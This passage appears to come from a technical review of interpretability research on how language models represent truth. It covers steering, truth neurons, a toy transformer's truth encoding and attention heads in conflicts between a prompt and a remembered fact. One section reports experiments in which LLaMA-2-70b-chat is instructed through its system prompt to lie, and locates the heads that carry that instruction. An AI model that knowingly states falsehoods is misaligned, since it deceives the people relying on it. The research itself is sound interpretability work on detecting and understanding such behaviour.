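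Li and colleagues' intervention raised Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a TruthfulQA score that combines truthfulness and informativeness. The score includes informativeness because a model can avoid falsehoods by giving empty answers, and Li and colleagues did find a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. They fitted the directions to TruthfulQA questions, and the gains on other benchmarks were modest. The intervention may partly have moved the model toward the style of TruthfulQA's correct answers, such as their caution. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by fitting directions to one dataset and steering on another.

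*Truth Neurons* instead makes models less truthful. The researchers gave six models TruthfulQA questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron, a single number inside an attention or feed-forward module, contributed to the probability of each answer. This method moves the neuron from a baseline to its actual value in 20 small steps and adds up the estimated changes. The researchers selected neurons that consistently favoured the correct answer and checked them on a separate half of the data. Most were in the middle layers, and some were in later ones.

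Setting 37 neurons to zero lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing 37 random neurons left it at 62.1%. The effect was smaller in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, for example, zeroing 655 neurons lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 49.4%.

These neurons are necessary for some of the models' correct answers, but it is doubtful that they are specific to truth. Intervening on the same 655 neurons had a far larger effect on OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 28.1%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. *Truth Neurons* treats such drops as evidence that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. But in both tests the model has to pick the correct option, so intervening on neurons that help it match an answer to a letter would also lower its accuracy. A test in the same format with no factual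 content, such as choosing the longer option, would help separate the two explanations.

### Models that are told to lie

Steering shows that a truth signal can affect an answer. By instructing a model to lie, researchers can study what happens when it has the right answer available but gives the wrong one. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) did this with LLaMA-2-70b-chat in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They used only those of Azaria and Mitchell's statements that a smaller model labelled correctly with a probability above 85%, so that wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance. They then used the system prompt to instruct the larger model either to be honest or to lie.

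Getting the model to lie consistently took some work because it was biased towards answering "False". Starting its reply for it with words such as "Oh that's an easy one!" reduced the bias. With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% of the time when told to lie. To be wrong that reliably, a model must have information about which statements are true.

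Campbell and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head's output at the last position under the honest prompt, then tested it under the lying prompt. In the early and middle layers, many probes still worked, with accuracies up to 90%. After about layer 23, many usually gave the wrong label, with accuracies as low as 10%. When prompted to lie, the model might first estimate whether the statement is true and then negate the result.

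However, the probes may have learned the model's planned answer rather than whether the statement is true. The planned answer always matches the truth of the statement under the honest prompt and contradicts it under the lying prompt. A probe that had learned the planned answer would therefore reverse in the same way, even if a representation of truth remained intact elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversal concerns truth, an intention to lie or the answer token.

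They also patched the lying model with attention outputs from the honest run. Replacing the outputs of all heads in layers 19 to 23, over the last 25 token positions, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left out one head at a time and found that only 46 of the 320 heads in these layers helped. Patching just those 46, or 0.9% of the heads in the network, raised accuracy to 83% on scientific facts, compared with 96% for the honest model.

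Campbell and colleagues selected the heads using 50 statements and one pair of prompts. With another lying prompt, patching the same heads restored 98% accuracy on scientific facts. Patching worked less well on other topics. With the original prompts, it raised accuracy on statements about inventions from 20% to only 40%, while the honest model reached 81%.

The honest and lying runs contain the same statement and differ only in the instruction. Patching therefore identifies these 46 heads as carrying the instruction's effect on the answer, not as detecting whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark instead changed the statement and kept the task fixed.

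In an experiment that bears more directly on truth, Campbell and colleagues changed the activations over the last 15 positions just enough that no linear probe could tell true statements from false ones there. They did this to five layers at a time. Editing most groups of layers made no noticeable difference, but editing layers 19 to 23 or layers 25 to 29 changed the model's accuracy. The model apparently relies on linearly readable truth information in those layers.

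### Which components write the signal

Vicidomini looked for the source of the signal in 14 small models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Vicidomini subtracted the false sentence's activation from the true one's in each true-false pair, then found the single direction along which these differences were largest. On the 45 pairs of common facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and a full linear probe reached 0.989, so the direction captured most but not all of the readable information.

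That comparison depends on ending every sentence with a full stop, so that both sentences in a pair have the same last token. When Vicidomini removed the full stops, the average gap between the full probe and the single axis shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. Without full stops, truth would have looked almost perfectly one-dimensional, but only because the differing last words were contributing to the reading.

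Vicidomini then tested separately how well each layer's attention output and feed-forward output distinguish true from false. At the layer where truth was most readable, attention had the higher AUROC in all 14 models. The lead ranged from 0.006 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 0.137 in one of the two Granite models. It reached Vicidomini's minimum for a clear difference, 0.03, in ten models but not in the other four.

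This result is only correlational, so it doesn't show that attention works out whether the sentence is true. A feed-forward layer at an earlier token could do that, and attention could then copy the result to the full stop, where it becomes readable.

One layer after the peak, the feed-forward output began to oppose the axis in 13 of the 14 models, pushing true sentences towards the false side relative to false ones. In the other model, Phi-2, it already did so at the peak. Vicidomini then found that when the axis was fitted at a different layer, the reversal still came one layer later. An axis fitted to a layer's final output includes what the feed-forward step has just added, which makes that step appear to support the axis. When Vicidomini fitted the axis just before the feed-forward step, the feed-forward output generally opposed it from the start, while attention supported it. The opposition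 is therefore real in most of these models, but the apparent reversal is largely an artefact of where the axis was fitted. The Granite models, which send different tokens through different feed-forward subnetworks, follow the pattern less consistently.

Vicidomini also zeroed the feed-forward outputs in the three layers after the peak. This made truth more readable in all nine models tested, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.21. In Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.847, whereas zeroing attention lowered it to 0.593. Removing only the part of the feed-forward output that lay along the axis raised AUROC in 17 of 18 tests, by an average of just 0.014. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

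Feed-forward layers pushing directly against the axis therefore cannot explain most of the loss after the peak. All of these interventions were evaluated by how well an axis separates the sentences, not by what the model goes on to write. They provide causal evidence about what makes truth readable, but they don't test whether the model uses the truth signal.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about where the signal comes from. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented entities, for example "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and found that feed-forward layers contributed 5.66 times as much of the signal as attention did. Vicidomini tested the same model, so a difference between models can't account for the disagreement. The measurements themselves are very different:

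| | Vicidomini | Galeone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Whether a statement is true | Whether an entity exists |
| Where they read it | At the full stop of a complete statement | At the end of a question, before the answer |
| Direction | Fitted to activations | Cautious opening words minus confident ones |
| Measure | AUROC at one middle layer | Total movement along the direction, summed over layers |
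| Attention | 0.898 | +7.5 |
| Feed-forward | 0.882 | +42.3 |

The totals measure how far a component moves the residual stream, whereas AUROC doesn't depend on the size of the component's output. Galeone and colleagues also derive their direction from the model's output vocabulary, with words like "Unfortunately" at one end and "The" at the other. Most of the feed-forward contribution arises in the last eight of 26 layers, shortly before the model outputs its next word. The ratio therefore mainly shows that late feed-forward layers push the model towards a cautious opening in response to an invented name.

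These results are compatible because attention can make the truth of a statement readable in the middle layers, while feed-forward layers near the end of the network steer the model toward a cautious reply.

### Detecting a problem without acting on it

From layer 5 of Gemma 2-2B-it onwards, a linear probe separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The model therefore had the information needed to identify every invented entity, but it still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about them.

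Galeone and colleagues tried to use the signal they had detected to make the model refuse. Adding the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of question made it refuse less often. Adding a direction built from cautious and confident words worked better, reducing made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.

Galeone and colleagues explain the difficulty geometrically. The cosine similarity between their word-based directions for detection and refusal is 0.12, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular. The similarity stays between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, and instruction tuning hardly changes it. They interpret the small positive value as a stable sign of the gap between detecting and acting.

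The choice of words could produce much of that value. The detection direction is the average of five word vectors minus the average of five others, and the refusal direction does the same with four and four. "I" counts positively in both and "The" negatively in both, while "It" has opposite signs. Each shared word contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05, so the total is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05. If different words had perpendicular vectors of length 1, the two directions would have lengths $\sqrt{0.4}$ and $\sqrt{0.5}$, and their cosine similarity would be

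$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}}\approx 0.11$$

The same overlap would appear in every model. The difference-of-means direction doesn't depend on chosen words, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.06, so the conclusion that the detection and refusal directions are far apart still holds.

Rotating the detection direction 15° towards refusal had a stronger effect. On 30 questions containing plausible invented facts, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", refusals rose from 13% to 60%, with one new refusal among 55 real questions. But this test compared the rotated direction only with no intervention. A smaller trial on 20 questions also tested the unrotated direction. Refusal rates were 90% with rotation and 85% without it, a difference of one answer, so the benefit of the rotation itself is unproven.

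The angle between the two directions also does not predict behaviour. Their cosine similarity in Llama-3.2-1B is 0.20, yet the model refused all the questions about invented entities without any steering. Some information about unfamiliar names must affect its refusals in another way.

The difference in task may explain the contrast with Marks and Tegmark's success better than geometry does. Marks and Tegmark asked the model whether a statement was true, so the truth value was the answer. A model given a question about Norlandia is not asked whether the place exists. To refuse, it has to connect what it has detected to a different behaviour, and training may not have built that connection.

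Sadeghi and Becker found a related limit when they steered models towards "I don't know" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They sampled five further answers to each question to see how consistently a model repeated its mistakes. Among questions the model never answered correctly, steering raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points when its wrong answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points when it repeated the same one. Even when at least one sample was correct, steering rarely made the model give the correct answer.

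## A small transformer that learns to separate true from false

Steering experiments show that some models use information about truth, but not how they compute it or why they learn to. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues address both questions in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer simple enough that they could read its calculation from its weights.

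### Why tracking truth could help prediction

Training only rewards a model for predicting the next token, so detecting that a statement is false helps only if it makes the following text easier to predict. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that it does, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat.

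They looked for this pattern in MAVEN-FACT, a corpus that labels whether each event mentioned in an article happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions labeled as certain, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If certain-false events were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs from the same article would consist of two of them. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice that. If one event in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is too rises from 2.1% to 4.3%.

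These labels mark whether an article says an event happened, not whether the article's claims are true. Li, Peng and colleagues explain in *MAVEN-FACT* (2024) that annotators judged each event from the text alone. "Certain-false" means that the event did not happen according to the article, so "The army did not attack" contains a certain-false event even if the sentence is true. The articles come from Wikipedia, where Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected them for *MAVEN*, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. The check therefore shows that mentions of events that didn't happen cluster in encyclopedia articles. This is hardly evidence for the hypothesis, though it is still plausible because some writers are less reliable than others.

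Ravfogel and colleagues then built artificial data in which the hypothesis holds by design. Every training example has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, such as "France Paris Spain Madrid". Here $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, and $g(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$. In each example, both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose a model has memorised every fact and has to predict $y'$. If it knows that the coin came up "true", it can predict $g(x')$ with certainty. If it doesn't know, the best it can do is to give $g(x')$ a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the rest over the other attributes. Not knowing costs it $\log_2\frac{1}{\rho}$ bits on each true example and $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ extra bits on each false one. When there are many attributes, the average cost is the binary entropy of $\rho$:

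$$H_2(\rho)=\rho\log_2\frac{1}{\rho}+(1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

This is 1 bit at $\rho=0.5$, 0.72 bits at $\rho=0.8$ and 0.08 bits at $\rho=0.99$. A model can avoid nearly all of this loss by checking whether $y$ matches $g(x)$, since a mismatch means the coin came up "false".

### How a true pair cancels

The simplest version of the model has 20 subjects and 20 attributes, matched one to one. Each token has its own input coordinate, $e$, and its own output coordinate, $u$, which determines that token's score as the next word. The single attention head gives equal weight to all tokens so far. It multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix $W$, averages the results and adds the average to the residual stream. There is no feed-forward layer. The model then divides the resulting vector by its length, a simplified form of the layer normalisation in real transformers. Only $W$ changes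 during training.

With $\rho=0.8$, $W$ developed a regular structure, which Ravfogel and colleagues summarise like this:

$$We_x=-\alpha_1e_x+\beta_1u_{g(x)}\qquad We_y=\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2u_y$$

The four coefficients are positive, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs. "France" thus raises the score of "Paris" and subtracts its own input coordinate. "Paris" does the reverse, adding the coordinate for "France" and lowering its own score. If all four coefficients are 1, the contributions are:

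| Contribution from | France, input | Italy, input | Paris, output | Rome, output | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| France + Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France + Rome | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |

The true pair cancels completely, and the false pair does not cancel at all. With other coefficients, the true pair may leave a remainder, but its squared length is always $2\alpha_1\alpha_2+2\beta_1\beta_2$ less than the false pair's.

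### From a difference in length to a truth direction

A linear probe can't detect this difference directly. Before normalisation, the vector at the attribute is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and one that depends on the attribute. The vectors for the two true pairs, France–Paris and Italy–Rome, therefore add up to the same total as those for the two false pairs, France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Any linear score has the same total over the true pairs as over the false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

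Normalisation solves the problem. At the attribute, the residual stream also contains the token's own vector and a vector for its position, each of length 1. Attention averages over two tokens, which halves the contribution of the pair. If the terms that $W$ adds for the two positions cancel, the squared length is 2 after a true pair and 2 + 4/4 = 3 after a false one. Dividing by the length turns the position coordinate, which was 1 in both cases, into $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ for true pairs and $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ for false ones. A probe that reads this one coordinate and puts its threshold at 0.64 classifies every pair correctly. (The paper's own formula for the gap gives a larger value because the proof leaves out the halving, but the separation doesn't depend on that.)

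The same cancellation makes the next prediction sharper after a true pair. We can compare "France Paris Spain" with "France Rome Spain", again using coefficients of 1 and leaving out the position terms in $W$. After the true pair, "Madrid" scores 0.27 and every other attribute scores 0. After the false pair, the whole vector is longer, so the score of "Madrid" shrinks to 0.24. "Paris", left over from the first subject, also scores 0.24, and "Rome" scores −0.24. The model is therefore less confident in "Madrid", which is appropriate if the second attribute will be random.

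Oddly, this structure doesn't need any false examples to form. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large training steps are enough to produce it in a slightly simplified model:

1. The first step, on predicting $y$ from $x$, makes "France" raise the score of "Paris".
2. A second step on the same prediction makes "France" subtract its own coordinate. Because the model divides by length, shrinking that coordinate makes "Paris" a larger share of what remains.
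3. The third step is on predicting $y'$. What is left of the first pair gets in the way of that prediction, so "Paris" learns to cancel it.

True examples drive all three steps, and false ones contribute almost nothing. The structure appears even at $\rho=1$, where $H_2(\rho)$ is zero and tracking truth brings no benefit. In this model, the cancellation removes clutter and, as a side effect, distinguishes false pairs from true ones.

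That changes once the model can also learn where to attend. When it trains only on true examples, it soon attends almost exclusively to the current subject, and no truth signal forms unless some examples are false, even one in a thousand. Perhaps training on the rare false examples keeps the model attending to the first pair, but the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues doesn't explain this.

### Two phases of training

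They then trained every part of the model, including the token vectors and the attention weights, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with $\rho=0.99$. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and completed more than 99% of the true sequences correctly. It was just as confident in $g(x')$ after a false pair, where that answer is almost always wrong.

The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the model had seen around a million examples, roughly 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to $g(x')$ after a false pair. Probes could separate true from false only after the normalisation step, as the simple model predicts. The attention head averaged roughly equally over the first subject and attribute, so uniform attention is a fair approximation here.

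The assumption that token vectors don't overlap holds up less well. With fixed random vectors, 32 subjects and a width of 512, $W$ had nearly the same pattern as before. When the model could adjust the vectors, the pattern partly disappeared because some of the memorisation moved into the vectors. Results also varied more between runs. In one such run, the contributions of a true pair still cancelled, but through a somewhat different arrangement.

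The signal also appeared in a different position than in pretrained models, where researchers usually find a strong signal at the end of the statement. According to the final version of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, probes at the second subject reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.96 for widths of 64 to 256 and up to 4,096 facts, but stayed at chance when the width was 32. Probes at the first attribute, where the false statement ends, reached at most 0.62. Adding layers brings the small model closer to the pretrained pattern. In four of five runs with three layers, it marked the first attribute as true or false and then copied the result to the second subject.

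### Tests on natural language

To get closer to real models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with feed-forward layers on sentences from CounterFact. They paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones, again with $\rho=0.99$. The same two phases appeared, and by the end of training the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly.

However, each of these models learned only one relation, such as where people work. The experiments therefore don't test whether cancellation would produce a direction that carries over between topics, as Marks and Tegmark's direction did.

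The mechanism also does not explain negation. It detects only whether a subject and an attribute belong together, so it would classify "Bhopal is not in India" as true. It could account for the association signal that Bürger and colleagues had to separate from truth, but a model would need another step to handle the "not".

To study a model trained on ordinary text, the researchers used checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model. They gave it groups of four CounterFact statements in which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often it completed the last statement correctly, how well a probe could tell true context from false, and how much more uncertain the model was after false context (the "entropy gap").

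| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see something like the two phases, because the entropy gap keeps growing after memorisation levels off. But most of the probe's improvement comes while the model is still memorising. They suggest that training a real model keeps introducing new facts, which would blur the phases. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the table would look much the same if there were only one phase.

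They also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. Attention's small lead over feed-forward layers in Vicidomini's models is compatible with attention making a comparison, but it isn't evidence for cancellation in particular. Nobody has yet shown that a large model computes truth this way.

### False sentences before a true one

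If the hypothesis is right, false statements in a prompt should also make a model less likely to complete the next statement correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on LLaMA3-8B, using CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct language was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones.

They then tried to reverse the effect by adding three times the difference of means at every position in layer 11, where their probe worked best. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. The result suggests that the truth direction has some influence on how the model responds to misleading context, though they don't report a comparison with a random direction of the same length.

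The drop in probability may have a simpler explanation. All the sentences concern the same relation, so the model may learn from two wrong answers that a person's name doesn't reliably predict their language in this prompt. It could learn that without any general notion of truth. A better test would put false statements about chemistry or geography before the language question, because a general truth signal should still lower the model's confidence.

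*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It measured how much context changes the direction of a model's truth representations. Across all the models studied, this change correlated only weakly with context's effect on the model's preference for "True" over "False". Changes in the size of the representation correlated more strongly, at 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle layers on some datasets, but not consistently.

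### Truth as the most frequent answer

In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows its subject. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise describe the truth that models encode as consistency with the majority of the training data. Because the errors are random, the correct attribute can be the most frequent even when most examples are false. With 512 attributes and 90% of examples false, the correct attribute would follow its subject about 10% of the time and any particular wrong one about 0.2%.

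Falsehoods in real text often agree with each other, as common misconceptions do. If the false examples always used the same wrong attributes, so that "France" went with "Lyon" every time, information about how the coin landed would still save $H_2(\rho)$ bits, but only by identifying which of two sets of answers to expect. At $\rho=0.5$, nothing in the data would show which set was true.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this difference experimentally, using models' answers rather than their activations. He trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others they followed one consistent false rule. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions his error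 generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the correct solution. With a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, scoring 54.5–56.8% with random errors and 49.3–50.7% with consistent ones. In one other experiment, however, the model favored the correct answer over a single false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

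The results depend heavily on Krestnikov's scoring method. When he compared the correct solution with only the one wrong solution that appeared in training, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct one in 87.4% of cases. Much of that advantage arises because random errors split their probability among many different answers, so the correct answer easily outscores each one. Krestnikov had suspected that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but the two experiments he designed to show this turned out to measure the same splitting.

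His results offer a partial alternative to the co-occurrence hypothesis. Models can learn to slightly favour correct answers because errors are unpredictable, even if false statements don't cluster. This explains a preference in what models write, but not a truth direction inside them.

When the errors were consistent, the model usually preferred the more frequent solution. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20. If the cancellation mechanism learned from data like these, it would retrieve the common falsehood as the matching answer, and a probe would classify that falsehood as true.

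## Head-by-head studies of prompts that contradict a remembered fact

When a prompt contradicts a fact that a model remembers, the model may give either the remembered answer or the one in the prompt, and a truth direction doesn't determine which. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 traced this competition to individual attention heads. In all three, altering a small share of a model's heads could change many of its answers, but the studies disagree about what those heads do.

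### Measuring one head's contribution

A researcher can apply the logit lens to the output of a single attention head at the last position and read off how much the head adds to the score of each possible next word. For the iPhone prompt, the comparison of interest is

$$\Delta_h=\text{logit}_h(\text{Google})-\text{logit}_h(\text{Apple})$$

where $\text{logit}_h$ is the contribution of head $h$ alone. A head that adds 2 to "Google" and 0.5 to "Apple" has a $\Delta$ of 1.5, so it favours the counterfactual token. A head with a negative $\Delta$ favours the factual one.

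A negative $\Delta$ doesn't show whether the head raised "Apple" or lowered "Google", because adding 1 to "Apple" gives the same $\Delta$ of −1 as subtracting 1 from "Google". $\Delta$ also measures only a head's direct effect on the output, not any change the head causes in later layers.

### False capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that give a country a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the country's capital. They combined 248 countries, plus a few alternative names, with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts. They let the model write a full sentence and checked whether it contained the true capital or the false one, in this example "Warsaw" or "London".

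The researchers ran the prompts on GPT-2 models and on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in it. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave the remembered capital. Larger models also gave the remembered capital more often, and this increase appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries.

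Models were also less likely to repeat the false city when its name was common, like Beijing, than when it was rare, like Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Simply copying the word after "is" would work equally well for both cities, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

To look for the heads involved, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4B answered from memory and 100 that it answered from the prompt. They computed each head's logit difference on these, then multiplied the outputs of the most promising heads by various constants. The strongest effect came from head 7 in layer 15, which they called a memory head. Multiplying its output by −0.7 had this effect on the full set of prompts:

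| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False city from the prompt | 26% | 86.2% |
| Remembered capital | 43% | 4% |

A negative multiplier reverses the head's output, which is a more drastic change than removing it.

Part of the effect came from how the model phrased its answers. Before the intervention, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of" and the country's name. Afterwards, 57,440 did, and 92% of those contained the false city. Many of the answers that named neither city before the intervention had only repeated the country's name. Reversing the head may have made the model repeat the prompt's whole sentence, including the false city. Yu and colleagues suggest something similar, but they didn't test it.

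Pushing the model toward the remembered capital was much harder. Amplifying the same head raised the share of answers that gave the remembered capital from 43% to only about 50%. Yu and colleagues point out that feed-forward layers store facts, so changing attention alone may not be enough.

They then examined the head's weights, splitting them into their main directions and converting each direction into the words it affects most. Many of these words were geographical, such as "Italian", "Greece" and "Brazil", so they concluded that the head handles geographical information, not truthfulness in general. When they applied the same intervention to CounterFact, which covers many other subjects, both kinds of answer became less common.

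Yu and colleagues found another head, in layer 11, that had a similar effect on the capitals prompts, but its weights showed no geographical theme. Geographical content may therefore not be what makes a head useful for steering.

### How "Google" beats "Apple" in GPT-2 small

Ortu and colleagues covered a broader range of facts, and their prompts repeat a sentence, which makes copying easier. They used CounterFact prompts for GPT-2 small and drew another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B. Pythia predicted the counterfactual token about 70% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-2 small.

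Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that the model completes correctly on its own. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) checked this in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that GPT-2 small does so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, while Pythia does so for 9,137. So in nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the model would not have ranked the true answer first even without a competing false answer such as "Google".

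Ortu and colleagues first read the residual stream at every position and layer. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the true answer was most visible at the subject. At the subject's position in the second sentence, the first feed-forward layer raised the true answer's average logit from 0.9 to 1.93. The false answer was most visible at the position where it appears in the prompt. At the last position, both answers' logits rose to about 15 by the final layer, and the false answer's logit began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. Dotsinski and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia the true answer was not concentrated at the subject.

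To find out what put the false answer ahead, Ortu and colleagues calculated $\Delta$ for each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. Attention contributed more in almost every layer. In the rerun by Dotsinski and colleagues, its contribution peaked at about 1.3, in layers 7 and 9, while the feed-forward peak was about 0.7. (The layers of GPT-2 small are numbered 0 to 11.) In the last layer, attention instead favoured the true answer, by about 0.8.

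A few heads account for much of the push towards each answer. Two heads supplied 75% of layer 7's push towards the false answer, and another two supplied 65% of layer 9's. Ortu and colleagues also added up every negative $\Delta$ in the network, which represents the push towards the true answer, and found that two heads supplied 70% of the total: L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) with 33% and L11H10 with 37%.

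The two heads that favour "Apple", L10H7 and L11H10, mainly attend to "Google", just like the heads that copy it. They change the logit of "Google" by −1.13 and −1.05 on average, the lowest values of any heads in the network. Their contributions to "Apple" are below the average for their layers. They therefore favour the true answer by lowering the score of the false one, not by recalling the fact.

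Removing both heads reduced GPT-2 small's share of factual answers on these prompts from 4.13% to 0.65%, so most of its few correct answers depend on these heads. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* that the heads suppress copying in general, and the drop doesn't show that they recognise "Google" as false.

Ortu and colleagues also sorted the prompts by how similar the two answers are in meaning. The more similar they were, the more often the models gave the true one, and for the most similar pairs Pythia-6.9B did so almost 45% of the time. They describe this as the model confusing the two words. A possible reason is that words with similar meanings often have similar output vectors, so a head that raises the logit of "Google" also raises that of "Apple" somewhat. This makes $\Delta$ smaller and reduces the advantage of copying.

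### Multiplying two attention weights

If L10H7 and L11H10 lower the score of "Google" because they attend to it, making them attend to it more strongly should lower the score further. In each head, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight with which the final "by" attends to "Google" by 2, 5, 10 or 100. Multiplying by 5 worked best, raising factual answers from 4% to about 50%. The intervention changed only two of the 33,264 attention weights that GPT-2 small computes for a prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, multiplying three weights by 5 raised factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

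The averages given above allow a rough estimate of how strong this intervention is. Suppose that everything the two heads do to the logit of "Google" comes from attending to that word, and that nothing changes in later layers. Then multiplying the weights by 5 multiplies the contributions by 5:

| Head | Normal effect on "Google" | With $\alpha=5$ | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | −1.13 | −5.65 | 4.52 |
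| L11H10 | −1.05 | −5.25 | 4.20 |
| Both | −2.18 | −10.90 | 8.72 |

A drop of 8.72 logits divides the odds of "Google" against any word whose logit stays the same by $e^{8.72}$, or about 6,000. Only about half of the answers became factual, which is fewer than one might expect from a change that large.

The estimate is probably too high because the heads are not independent. In *copy suppression*, a head lowers the score of a word that the model is about to predict and that already appears in the prompt. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that both heads do this and that L11H10 partly takes over when L10H7 is removed. Conversely, L11H10 should suppress "Google" less when L10H7 has already pushed its score far down. The final normalisation also dampens the effect, because it shrinks every logit when the heads add a large vector. The contributions are also averages, so they may be much smaller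 on some prompts.

Campregher and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 10,000 prompts and counted the factual answers at each setting:

| $\alpha$ | Factual answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (no change) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

With $\alpha=0$, the heads give no attention to the false word but can still attend to the rest of the prompt. The 65 factual answers match the 0.65% that Ortu and colleagues reported for removing the heads. If they removed the heads completely, then almost all of the heads' influence on these answers comes from attending to the false word, as assumed in the estimate. With $\alpha=100$, the model gives neither answer in most cases. Attention weights at one position normally add up to 1, so a multiplier this large takes the head far outside the range of its training.

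As a control, Campregher and colleagues changed random heads in the same layers. Even with multipliers up to 10, GPT-2 small mostly kept giving the false answer, so the effect depends on which heads are changed. The faulty selection of prompts had little influence on the result. When Dotsinski and colleagues kept only the 6,098 prompts that met the stated condition and to which the model gave one of the two answers, setting $\alpha=5$ still raised the factual share from 4.98% to 46.15%. Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, raised factual accuracy further by boosting several such heads together and weakening the heads that copy.

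### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, also used questions about capital cities to study where a model gets each answer from. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly without a misleading sentence in the prompt. A typical prompt says that Rome is the capital of France and then asks for France's capital.

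Researchers blocked the last position in GPT-2 XL from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, across nine layers at once, and measured the change in the model's answer. In the question, blocking "capital" had an effect in the early to middle layers, and blocking "France" had one slightly later. The false sentence, which gave Rome as the capital of France, became important in the middle to late layers. When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made that answer more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. The model thus seems to retrieve the remembered capital partly from the country's name in the false sentence.

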